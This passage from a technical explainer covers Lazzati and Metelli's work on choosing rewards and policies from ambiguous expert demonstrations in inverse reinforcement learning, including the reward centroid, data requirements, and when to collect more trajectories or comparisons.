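The maximum is over the rewards that fit, and both returns use the candidate $r$. In the example, $I$ is 0.75, while the best policy under the true reward earns only 1, so the data is nearly useless for this purpose. The minimum can be hard to compute over all fitting rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm only for judging how much better one policy is than another. With a short list of sampled rewards and a table of states, the minimum can be computed with a linear program.

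If the robust choice has to be a reward instead of a policy, it may not fit the demonstrations. It lies at the centre of the candidates, and the centre of a set can be outside the set, as the centre of a ring is not on the ring.

The average loss is easier to minimise, because the best policy for the average reward minimises it. But the average depends on how the learner weights the candidate rewards. A common choice treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner sees any demonstrations. Their alternative limits the size of the value function and of the differences between actions, and gives equal weight to all the policies they consider.

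For a soft-optimal expert, the average then has a simple form. Every reward that fits the policy is $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ plus terms in the unknown values $v$. The limits on $v$ are symmetric around zero, so those terms average out and leave

$$\bar r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Lazzati and Metelli call this the reward centroid. For a strictly optimal expert, it is 1 for the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 for the other actions there. A program can compute either one from the recordings alone, without a model of the dynamics.

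The centroid rewards the expert's actions, wherever they now lead. In the rewired rooms it rewards pressing y in A, which keeps the agent in A with a suboptimality of 1. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. In a 10-by-10 grid where the effects of the arrow actions were reversed in the target, the resulting policies repeated the expert's actions as far as possible. That is sensible if the expert cares about the actions themselves, but not if she cares where she ends up, and the simulations had no true reward to show which she cared about.

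Estimating the centroid of a soft-optimal expert can also take a lot of data. In an example with 20 states and five actions, each state appears in at least 10% of trajectories and each action has a probability of at least 5%. The proven bound requires about 26 million trajectories to estimate every entry to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For a strictly optimal expert, about 60 are enough to find the centroid exactly. The 26 million figure is a worst-case guarantee and the real requirement is surely much lower, but rare actions are hard to estimate from a handful of trajectories under any method.

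Lazzati and Metelli designed the centroid for a learner with no other information. A learner who also has many demonstrations of related tasks can weight the candidate rewards by how well they agree with those tasks. If she knows that the experts care about places and not about buttons, she should exclude the candidates that give reward for buttons before averaging.

### When to ask for another trajectory

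A designer can use the uninformativeness to decide whether to choose a policy now or collect more data. She samples rewards that fit the demonstrations about equally well, then finds the robust policy, whose worst loss in the target environment across those rewards is smallest. If she can tolerate that loss, she accepts the policy. Otherwise she needs more data, and she can use the sampled rewards to see which kind would help.

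Another target trajectory is useful if the candidate rewards imply different behaviour in the target. They do in the rewired rooms, where ten more choices would typically leave odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of the true reward. Going to B would then have an expected loss of about 0.03, compared with a worst-case loss of 0.75 for the robust policy without those choices.

If the candidates predict the same behaviour in the target, the designer can use any of them there. To use the reward elsewhere, she should record the expert under dynamics where the predictions differ.

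If a demonstration is too expensive or dangerous, the designer can ask the expert to compare two behaviours instead. Lazzati and Metelli's framework treats both demonstrations and comparisons as constraints that rule out some candidate rewards. In the rewired rooms, the true and shaped rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite order, so one reliable answer about whether the agent should go to B or stay in A would be enough to tell them apart.
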